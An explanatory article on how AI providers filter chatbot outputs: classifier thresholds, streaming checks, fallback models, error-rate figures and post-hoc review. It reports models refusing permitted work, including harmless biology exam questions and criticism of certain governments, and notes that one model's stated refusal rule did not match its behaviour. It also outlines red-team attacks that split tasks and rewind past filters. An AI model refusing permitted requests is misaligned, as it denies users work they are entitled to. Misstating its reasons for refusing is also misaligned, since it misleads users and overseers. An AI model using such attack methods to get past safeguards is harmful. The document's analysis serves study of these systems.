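# Automated filtering of language model outputs: reasons, appeals and responsibility for errors

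## What checks stand between a model's answer and the user?

Automated filtering of language model outputs is the use of software to decide whether an AI chatbot's answer may reach the user. Providers, the companies that run the models and set their rules, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They train their models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not always work. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model may produce harmful text in response to an innocent prompt as well as a carefully built malicious one. Without a further check, that text goes straight to the user. Providers therefore add filters, which are automated checks, separate from the answering model, on what goes in and what comes out. Deployers, the businesses that build products on a provider's model, can often adjust these filters or add more.

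A filter can stop an answer that the provider's rules allow, which is a wrongful block, or let through one that they forbid, which is a missed harm.

Filters are only one place to intervene. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image generators, lists two others: the training data and the model itself, which further training can steer. Changing either may require new data or slow retraining. A filter is quicker to add and change, which probably explains much of its appeal to companies that release a new model every few months.

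### One request from start to finish

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for help with a stabbing scene. The first check is on the request. On Azure OpenAI, the cloud service through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models, classifiers score each prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*. If the prompt scores too high, the call fails and the novelist gets an error.

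If the prompt passes, the model may still turn the novelist down. The model writes this reply, called a trained refusal, because its training made such a reply likely. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists a written constitution, feedback from human reviewers and classifiers as parts of that training. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for developers, distinguishes trained refusals from a filter's blocks. A block carries a machine-readable signal, while a trained refusal is ordinary prose that looks to the software like any other answer.

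A trained refusal and a filter's block may look the same on a chat screen, but a novelist can reply to the refusal, explain the book, and perhaps get a different response. A filter doesn't take part in the conversation, although the explanation does become part of the text it scores. To stop a model from refusing novelists, the provider has to retrain it, whereas a filter that blocks too many novelists may only need a change to its threshold.

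When the model produces an answer, a second set of classifiers scores it and can withhold it, cut it off or replace it. Several classifiers may run at once, each tuned to one type of harm. Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material, a matching task that requires no judgment about meaning.

If no check triggers, the user sees the scene. The provider may then keep a record and later review it for patterns that no single message would show, and it can warn or ban an account. For its most capable models, Anthropic retains all traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests.

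The filter can also fail to run. According to Microsoft's documentation as of late 2024, if the filtering system was down or too slow, the request would still complete unfiltered, with an error message in the accompanying data. Microsoft put availability ahead of safety in that case and left deployers to notice that the filter had not run.

### Scores and thresholds

A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, and for this job it is usually smaller than the model it guards. Given a request $x$ and an answer $y$, it computes a number between 0 and 1, its estimate that the text is harmful. The filter compares that number with a threshold $\eta$ that somebody has chosen. In the notation of Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, the filter blocks when

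$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid x, y) \ge \eta.$$

Suppose the novelist's scene scores 0.6 and a real threat against a neighbour scores 0.7. A threshold of 0.65 blocks only the threat. A threshold of 0.55 blocks the scene as well, and one of 0.75 lets both through. But some other novelist will write a scene that scores 0.8, and some threat in quiet language will score 0.4, and no threshold can allow that scene while blocking that threat. Raising the threshold reduces wrongful blocks but misses more harms, and lowering it does the opposite. The provider needs a better classifier to reduce both.

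Cloud services offer this threshold as a few preset levels. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, the classifier rates its confidence that a text is harmful as none, low, medium or high, and the deployer picks a filter strength. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a "low" filter blocks only text marked harmful with high confidence, while a "high" filter blocks even low-confidence cases, so a stronger filter has a lower threshold. Microsoft offers similar levels but grades severity instead of confidence. Its 2024 example blocks content of medium or high severity and allows content of low severity. A mild insult that is unmistakably an insult would rank high on Amazon's scale and low on Microsoft's, so a deployer who moves from one service to the other can't just copy the settings. Bedrock customers can test a setting before it affects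 users by switching on detect mode, which records what the filter finds without blocking anything, as described in AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

One way to set a filter's threshold is to start from the number of blocks that users will tolerate and work backwards. For several of the systems in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers set the threshold so that the classifier would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This fixes how often the filter triggers on ordinary traffic, but the researchers had to find out separately how many harmful answers get past it, by paying people to attack the system.

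The right setting also depends on whose definition of "harmful" applies. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for a strict and a loose version of Qwen3Guard, an open safety classifier, on several collections of prompts. It uses F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier flags harmless text or misses harmful text. For the largest model, the strict version scored higher than the loose one on Aegis (85.7 against 75.5) but lower on ToxicChat (75.3 against 80.1). The compilers of each collection defined "harmful" differently, and Kavumba and colleagues suspect a policy mismatch of this kind where loose versions score higher than their own classifier.

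A provider can ease the trade-off by checking doubtful cases more thoroughly. In one design that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that needs little computation screened every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a stronger one, which made the decision. Because a flag from the first classifier led only to a second check, its threshold could be low without annoying users. The final version does the first screening with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the answering model has already produced while writing. Anthropic estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the computation.

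### Checking an answer that is still being written

Chatbots usually stream their answers, showing words on the screen as the model produces them. This makes checking the answer much harder than checking the request, because the filter has to classify a fragment instead of the whole text. There are three ways to deal with this, and each puts the burden on a different party.

The simplest check is to hold the whole answer and scan it before releasing it. The network security company F5 documents this pattern for its own product, which collects every piece of the answer before scanning it, even if the model streams. The classifier gets full context, and no unchecked text reaches the user. But the user has to wait until the model finishes writing, which may take a while for a long answer, and if the answer is blocked, the provider has paid for text it throws away.

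A second design checks the answer in pieces and releases each piece after its check. Both large cloud services do this by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode in which Bedrock buffers one or more pieces, scans them and then sends them on. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters between checks, which is often less than a sentence. Yu and colleagues argue for checking whole sentences. In their system, the user reads one sentence while the classifier checks the next and the model writes the one after that, so the check should add almost no delay after the first sentence.

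Partial answers mislead classifiers trained on complete ones. Yu and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3Guard of the same size, one built for whole answers and one for streams, by feeding them conversations from their own collection sentence by sentence. The whole-answer version flagged 45% of the harmless answers at some point, compared with 13% for the streaming version. The streaming version also flagged fewer harmless answers on four older test sets, but the difference was much smaller. It was slower to detect harm, catching 37% of harmful answers within two sentences, compared with 52% for the whole-answer version, so part of its advantage reflects the usual trade-off between avoiding false alarms and catching harm early.

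Repeated checking also causes more false alarms, because an answer that passes through twenty checks has twenty chances to fail one. If each check wrongly triggered 0.5% of the time, independently of the others, about 9.5% of harmless answers would be cut off. The real rate should be lower because successive checks look at nearly the same text, but it would still rise with the number of checks. One remedy is to require more than one alarm. Li and colleagues let the provider choose the number $k$ of harmful tokens that must appear before the answer stops. Their monitor came close to the accuracy of whole-answer checking after processing, on average, the first 18% of an answer.

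Kavumba and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict how harmful an unfinished answer is likely to become. For each fragment in the training data, they had four language models write several continuations, scored each finished version for harm and used the average as the target. A fragment such as "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but its likely continuations do, so it scores high. On 813 harmful answers, the filter intervened before the end of the first harmful sentence 92.6% of the time, against 89.9% for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. In nine out of ten of those answers, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence, so the test gives little evidence about long answers that become harmful late. A user whose answer is cut off may find nothing wrong with the fragment, because the filter acted on text that the model had not yet written.

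The third design shows text as soon as the model generates it and checks it in the background. Amazon calls this asynchronous mode, and Microsoft calls it the Asynchronous Filter. When the classifier finds a problem, the service stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, which is well over a hundred words. In Microsoft's own sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the copyright filter stops the song only after a long stretch has appeared. The deployer's software then has to remove the text from the screen, but the user may have already read or copied it. Amazon Bedrock cannot mask personal details such as names and email addresses in this mode.

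In 2024 Microsoft offered the asynchronous option only to customers it had approved. Microsoft's more recent *Content streaming* makes it available to all customers and suggests it for internal development tools and creative writing assistants, while recommending the buffered default for public-facing chatbots in regulated industries. The deployer therefore chooses between delaying the output and showing users text before it has been filtered, and users will rarely know which it chose.

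Anthropic's streaming filters can also stop an answer after part of it has been sent. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe first assesses the prompt alone. It then scores the answer in batches as the model writes, always together with the prompt, because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. If the classifier triggers midway, the stream ends. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the filter, because otherwise the refusals will continue.

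### Fallback to a weaker model

A system can pass a blocked request to another model, called a fallback, instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged the model's skills in cybersecurity and biology too dangerous to offer everyone, so it had a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, take over requests on those subjects. Anthropic set the filters cautiously and said they would catch some harmless requests. It expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions.

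The list has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, requests about offensive hacking techniques now go to Opus 4.8. Many biology requests that could serve good or bad ends, and a few tasks in building advanced AI models, go to the newer Opus 5. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback. The Claude apps switch models automatically, show a notice and label the answer, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the user has turned switching off, a block pauses the conversation instead. Developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

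Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that if a block interrupts a streamed answer, the replacement model continues from the partial text, so one answer can be written by two models. Without streaming, the replacement starts over and doesn't receive the first model's attempt. For about an hour afterwards, further requests in that conversation may go straight to the replacement, which avoids paying for another likely refusal.

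These filters check everything that goes into the model, including what the user types, files, web search results, material from connected services, and anything the system has stored in memory from earlier conversations. Anthropic says that content the user did not type can trigger a block. A programmer who asks for a summary of a security bulletin may lose access to Fable because the bulletin contains a code sample. Someone who connects an email account could, in principle, trigger the filter through a message from a stranger. If the user switches back to Fable while the original request is still in the conversation, the filter may act again. Azure's filter had a narrower scope in 2024, when Microsoft applied its four harm categories to the latest user message and offered an optional check of attached documents for hidden instructions.

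The same question can also meet different filters on different models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the company fits its safeguards to what each model can do. A virology request that Opus 5 would answer may therefore cause a fallback on Opus 5.5. Anthropic also considers "account trust signals", so two people who send identical words may get different treatment. Such a block depends on the combination of question, model and account, and the question itself may be ordinary.

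### How a block differs from removing a post

Output filtering differs from social media moderation, although its classifiers descend from tools that platforms built for human writing. Platforms remove posts that a person wrote and others could already read, whereas a blocked answer was never published. At most, one user saw part of it, and with a buffered filter nobody did.

The user also wrote only part of what the filter judged, since the model wrote the answer and a third party may have written any files or search results. The fault for a blocked answer may therefore lie with what the user wanted, a phrase in the model's answer, or a third party's web page. When a platform removes a post for a threat, by contrast, it is at least clear who made the threat.

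A phrase that triggers a filter might not come up again if the user resends the prompt. A model draws each token from a range of likely ones, and Hao and colleagues stress that a single prompt to a generative system can properly lead to an enormous range of results. A post, by contrast, stays the same each time a moderator looks at it. A second try may therefore pass if the trigger was in the wording of one answer. Anthropic warns developers that resending a refused request to the same model usually brings another refusal, as one would expect when the trigger is in the prompt.

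If a filter blocks an answer while the model is still writing it, the provider can't later restore the full answer the way a platform can restore a removed post, because the rest was never written. The provider can only lift the block and have the model write a new answer.

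## How often do the filters err, and who bears the errors?

When harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. In a made-up example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its blocks are correct.

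In general, let $\pi$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $t$ the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of blocks that are right is then

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

In the example, $\pi = 0.0001$, $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.005$, so 1.9% of blocks are correct. Catching all 100 harmful requests would raise this only to 2%. To make half of the blocks correct, the provider would have to cut wrongful flags to about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

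The same filter looks excellent on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful, because 99.5% of its blocks there are correct. A provider therefore can't use a benchmark to work out how many of its live blocks are mistakes unless it also knows how rare harm is in its own traffic. Estimating that from a random sample takes a lot of labelling, because if one request in 10,000 is harmful, people would have to label about 10,000 requests to find one. Labelling a sample of the blocks costs much less and shows how many were mistakes, but it doesn't show what harms the filter missed.

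A filter that is usually wrong when it blocks may still be worth having. In the example, the provider accepts about 53 wrongful blocks for each harmful request it stops. That seems worthwhile if the harm is help with a pathogen that could kill thousands, provided the attacker can't simply rephrase the request or go to another company, but not if the harm is a rude limerick. The wrongly blocked users bear the errors, though, and they may get little of the benefit.

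### What the figures for Claude Fable 5 count

Error figures for the filters on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that pass some requests to a weaker model, range from 0.01% to nearly 100%. Anthropic gave one figure in its launch announcement of June 2026 and others in its *System Card* (2026), a document of test results published the same day. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from several outside evaluators. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 exam questions to the model.

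| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch announcement | Sessions with at least one fallback | Under 5% |
| Anthropic, system card | Harmless test prompts refused, through the API | 0.01% |
| Anthropic, system card | Harmless test prompts refused, on claude.ai | 0.49% |
| Artificial Analysis, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Tasks with a fallback, across ten tests | About 8% |
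| Agents' Last Exam, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Long tasks that the filters interrupted | About 35% |
| Vals AI, in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* | Biology and cybersecurity questions refused | Nearly 100% |
| *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* | Exam questions blocked, across eight subjects | 36% |

A session may contain many requests. If every session had 20, fallbacks in 5% of sessions could mean that the filters stopped anywhere from 0.25% of requests (one in each affected session) to 5% (all of them in those sessions). The launch figure isn't an error rate, because it counts correct blocks as well as wrongful ones. It is also an average across all users. Anthropic arranged for most requests about biology and chemistry to fall back, so a biologist could be switched away from Fable in nearly every session while a programmer building websites rarely noticed the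 filters.

The system card's figures come from prompts on sensitive subjects that the model should answer, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Anthropic ran these tests with Fable's filters and fallback on and counted how often the model declined to engage. If a filter sent a question to the weaker model, Opus 4.8, and Opus answered it, that presumably didn't count as a refusal. The refusal rate would then leave out these switches, even if every one of a user's questions went to Opus.

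The outside evaluators counted fallbacks, which explains part of the gap. They also asked harder questions than most users do, many of them about science, where Artificial Analysis recorded most of its fallbacks. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are long, so the filters have many chances to interrupt. None of these rates predicts how often an ordinary user will encounter a block.

Vals AI scored Fable in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever the filters stopped and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% with the first method to 55.56% with the second, so the filters must have stopped more than a third of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many kinds of work, the score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an evaluator who published only that index would have almost completely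 missed the drop in science.

The unsigned test is small, but its design makes the blocks easy to interpret. The tester took 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and gave them to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through the same software. Opus answered all 120. Fable's filters blocked 43:

- high-school biology: 15 of 15
- virology: 11 of 15
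- college chemistry: 9 of 15
- college medicine: 8 of 15
- computer security, mathematics, philosophy and econometrics: none

One of the blocked questions asked about natural selection among giraffes. The filters blocked high-school biology questions more often than virology questions. The test's write-up stresses this difference, but with 15 questions in each subject it could be due to chance, unlike the difference between Fable and Opus.

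Different kinds of questions may explain why the result was zero for computer security but nearly 100% for cybersecurity in Vals AI's test. The exam questions ask about concepts, and Anthropic lists education and certification among the uses its cybersecurity filter should allow. Vals AI's questions may have been closer to actual hacking. "Cybersecurity" in a table of error rates can cover both kinds, so readers can't tell much from the label alone about who will be blocked.

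### Wrongful blocks on purpose

Anthropic intended many of these blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means that the company sets its classifiers to trigger even on requests it knows are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. To create the margin, the company sets a lower threshold than it would need if the classifiers' scores were exact. A classifier can then still block a dangerous request that it scores somewhat too low, or that an attacker has disguised to lower its score. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

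In biology the margin covered almost all queries. Researchers often handle dangerous material for good reasons. Makers of live vaccines grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to hold it back from everyone for weeks or months. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A biology student with access to Opus 4.8 but not Fable was no worse off than before the launch, but was paying for a product that worked much better for a philosophy student.

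For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's network by attacking it | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a margin |
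| Benign | Debugging, patching, analysing logs | Allow |

A professional who attacks networks with their owners' permission falls into the second group. Even when the work is legitimate, blocking it is correct under Anthropic's rules, so these blocks won't appear in any count of wrongful blocks. A provider can therefore lower its measured error rate by moving a disputed activity from its "allowed" list to its "forbidden" list, even though this helps no users. Anyone comparing two providers' error rates has to compare their rules first.

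The events of June 2026 suggest why a provider would lean towards blocking. Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the version of the same model with fewer filters, after learning of a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities and that all of them, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic believed the technique had only reached into the safety margin, but it had to suspend both models for all users because it couldn't check anyone's nationality in real time.

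When Fable returned on July 1, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say in its announcement how many more. One borderline miss had taken the product off the market for more than two weeks. Thousands of extra wrongful blocks on debugging would bring only complaints and perhaps some lost customers, so Anthropic has much less reason to avoid them.

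The biology filter, by contrast, became narrower in August. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In Anthropic's own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Students, doctors, and patients who want a lab result explained gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, so Anthropic says Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research.

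The 85% figure measures the fall in fallbacks, not how many dangerous requests now get through. Suppose the old filter had caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, 20 of them on dangerous requests, and the new one causes 1,500. Those 1,500 might include all 20 dangerous requests or only 10, and the total would have fallen by 85% either way. Raising the threshold alone would probably have let more dangerous requests through, but retraining can reduce both false alarms and missed dangerous requests. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research but gave no rate before or after. The improvement for harmless users is well supported, but it is unknown whether the new filter misses more dangerous requests.

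Any such figure also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in Fable 5.1, a later version that is better at hacking. Anthropic reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, although the filters still trigger more readily than those on Opus 5. A customer who measured the block rate in June would have had to measure it again in July, in August and for the next model.

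### How many harms get through

Missed harms are harder to count than wrongful blocks, partly because nobody complains about them. A provider can send its own harmful prompts through the system and count how many get a useful answer. According to the system card, Fable 5 gave useful answers to about 3.1% of harmful prompts through the API and about 1.5% on claude.ai.

These figures measure the whole system, including the model's trained refusals, and the filters seem to have contributed very little. Mythos 5, tested without filters, missed about 2.9%, which is within the margin of error of Fable's result through the API. Fable's new filters cover only a few subjects, while the test prompts covered 16 policy areas, such as violence and child safety. In most of those areas, users' protection depends mainly on how Anthropic trained the model.

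Catching more harmful prompts usually means refusing more harmless ones. On claude.ai, where Anthropic adds standing instructions to every conversation, Fable missed half as many harmful prompts as it did through the API, but it refused 0.49% of harmless ones instead of 0.01%. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the example at the start, and the test rates held for ordinary traffic, only about 2% of refusals on claude.ai would be right, compared with about half of those through the API. The true shares are probably higher, because Anthropic chose harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects, which most real requests don't involve.

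Attackers also don't send plain prompts and give up. For that reason the system card reports several tests of the cybersecurity filters alone:

- On ExploitBench, where the model has to write exploits for flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser, the filters flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They did so after 27 turns on average, so the model may have done a good deal of work first.
- Anthropic built an automated attacker from a version of Claude that doesn't refuse. It could take up to 400 turns, split a task into small parts and rewind whenever a filter stopped it. It got Fable to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 behind its own, weaker filters.
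- Participants in a public contest made about 100,000 attempts on similar filters attached to Opus 4.8. Two succeeded, both on simpler tasks. The participants could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Fable complied with none.
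- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed its own jailbreak within a few hours and got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After two more days it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack.

The partner and the institute both tested Fable's filters on single requests, and the partner's test would have given a missed-harm rate of zero. Providers are most likely to have trained their classifiers against public jailbreaks, so the partner's result is weak evidence of how the filters would handle a skilled attacker with a new idea. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust. The filters look strong against casual misuse, but they mostly just delay a patient expert. How much harm that delay prevents depends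 on whether anybody notices the attack before it succeeds.

The two kinds of error are hard to compare. A provider can estimate the wrongful-block rate by sampling what ordinary users ask. The missed-harm rate is harder to estimate because it depends on who is attacking and how hard they try, and the attackers who matter most are unlikely to join a contest to break the filter.

### Whose requests the errors hit

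A low average error rate can hide a high rate for a small group. In the Fable tests, the filters blocked every question in high-school biology and none in philosophy, so the rate is also high for some professions. The blocks affected developers more than app users, because a developer who had not set up the fallback got no answer at all.

Politics can also affect where errors occur. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested how readily ten models criticised governments. The Board, an independent body that Meta funds through a trust, rules on Meta's moderation decisions. One of the ten models was Meta's, and the others came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

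The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole, and inserted each target into seven fixed requests. Two requests asked for criticism in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick, three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify violence or joke about it. The Board sent every request to every model five times in March 2026. Technical failures reduced the number of responses from a possible 14,000 to 13,524.

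Classifiers then sorted the responses into refusals and answers, and agreed with human reviewers on about 97% of a separate sample of 390. The refusal category was broad enough to include a flyer that praised its target or a limerick that contained no criticism.

The models refused 14% of the requests for criticism about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The direction of the effect is clear, but the estimate of its size is rough because the sample had only ten places, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.

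These refusals came from the models' training. The Board switched off the content filters that the Google and Microsoft cloud services offer, and it received none of the error codes that a filter produces when it blocks something. The study therefore shows bias in the answering models but does not show whether filters would add to it.

Most of the gap came from some of the models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
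|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |

A provider can avoid the gap. GPT-5.2 refused often but almost evenly, and Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused to criticise anyone. Those two also had the lowest refusal rates for violent material, at 73% and 72% respectively, while every other model refused more than 90% of such requests. This may be the familiar trade-off between wrongful refusals and missed harms, although with two models it could be a coincidence.

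A refusal is wrongful only if the provider's rules allow the content, and the models' behaviour here is good evidence that the rules do. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the flyer all five times when the target was Donald Trump or King Charles III, and refused all five times for Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. In one refusal, about Turkey's president, it cited a rule covering "any political figure, regardless of country", but a rule that treats leaders alike could not produce this pattern. The Oversight Board also warns that a model's explanation of its own refusal does not reliably identify the cause.

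The Board could not determine the cause from outside. Training data, later training and deliberate restrictions are all possible. Taiwan's results suggest that the models did not simply learn which countries punish criticism. Taiwan was in the permissive group, yet Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests to criticise its leaders and institutions, against 47.5% for the other four permissive places. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5% respectively. For some other models, the Board's Taiwan table contradicts its text, as if someone had swapped the rows, but the Claude figures are consistent. The Claude models may have refused more often for Taiwan because they treat anything close to Chinese politics as sensitive.

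Whatever the cause, the refusals affected people the laws do not cover. The Board sent its requests from Australia, where criticising the Saudi or Thai government is legal. A Thai exile in Brisbane may get no help with a flyer against the king, while a neighbour who wants one against the British monarchy gets it immediately. The people with the most reason to protest against a repressive government are therefore the most likely to be refused.

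By contrast, the models refused 41% of requests for opinions for each group of places, and over 90% of requests involving violence for each. Some developers probably train their models to avoid political opinions, which frustrates everyone about equally. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed, and its models tended to answer with facts or several viewpoints. The large gap appeared where most models were generally willing to help but made exceptions.

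The Board made all its requests in English, so its results can't show whether requests in Thai or Arabic would be refused more often. Anthropic's system card covers seven languages, but its headline rates pool them. If Hindi had a refusal rate of 1.33% for harmless prompts and the other six languages had 0.35%, the average would still be the 0.49% that Anthropic reports for claude.ai, assuming equal numbers of prompts. Pooled rates can also hide differences between dialects, or between prompts that name different religious or ethnic groups. The Board's method would detect such differences if testers kept the harmless request fixed, changed only the language, dialect or group named, and compared refusal rates. Running each version with the filters on and then off would show whether the filter or the model causes any difference.

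## How does review after the fact work?

Providers also search past conversations for attacks on their filters and for other harms that got through. They may ban the user or call the police over what they find, so a mistake at this stage can harm someone far more than a withheld answer would.

### What providers keep

A provider can review only what it has stored. When a business uses OpenAI's models through the API, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. These may contain the prompts, the answers and the classifiers' results. When someone on one of ChatGPT's business plans deletes a conversation, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless the law requires OpenAI to keep it.

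Anthropic may keep data for much longer than these periods if its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules. It may then keep the text for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. If it kept both for as long as allowed, it would still have the scores for five years after deleting the text, and nobody could check whether they had been right.

Some businesses want the provider to keep none of their content, for instance because they handle medical or legal secrets. OpenAI lets approved API customers keep their content out of the logs, which is called zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic differ on their strongest models. Anthropic applies its 30-day retention rule to every business that wants to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing a system called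 Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns of misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrowly defined warning signal. This protects the customer's secrets, but a reviewer who receives the signal without the text presumably has little to check it against.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that even under zero retention, the company keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material so that staff can examine them, because the law requires it to report such material.

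### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. Classifiers, larger reasoning models and blocklists search users' content and behaviour for possible violations. Hash matching compares a short code computed from each file with the codes of known illegal files. Because nobody is waiting for an answer, these checks can run more slowly than a filter and examine more text. Other cases come from complaints by users and outsiders.

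Trained staff then read the flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. OpenAI says this step is needed because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without identifying what the person intended. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, act on it, or pass it on for a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for signs of serious real-world harm. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The post does not say how many flags reviewers read or what share they dismiss, so outsiders can't tell how often the automated stage is wrong.

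The review can end in several ways:

- The provider warns the user. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* lists prompts or answers that conflict with its rules among the usual reasons.
- It restricts or pauses the account for a time.
- It bans the user. OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.
- It reports the user to the police or to a child-protection body.
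- It retrains the filter on what it found. Under a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy that ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reproduces, the company may use flagged conversations to improve its detection of harmful content even if the user has opted out of training.

OpenAI treats threats to others differently from threats of self-harm. In September 2025 it directed suicidal users to crisis lines and did not refer them to the police, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It has since begun to alert parents in rare cases where its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. The parents get only the information they need to help and can't read the conversations.

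### What a longer view reveals

Suppose a user spends Monday evening raging about a former colleague, then on Thursday, in a new conversation, asks how to find out which gym somebody goes to. On its own, the second request looks like an ordinary question about finding a person, so only a system with some record of Monday's conversation could detect the danger.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one method, the safety summary. When a conversation contains signs of serious risk, a specially trained model writes a short factual note about them. OpenAI keeps the note for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses it in later conversations only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern. Review of one conversation can therefore change how ChatGPT responds in later ones without banning the user.

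In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the changes raised the rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so the 52% increase could be from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%. It designed the test conversations to be difficult, and they may not resemble real ones. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A mistake in a summary could make ChatGPT more cautious in its responses to someone for weeks, and that person would have no obvious way to find out why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries.

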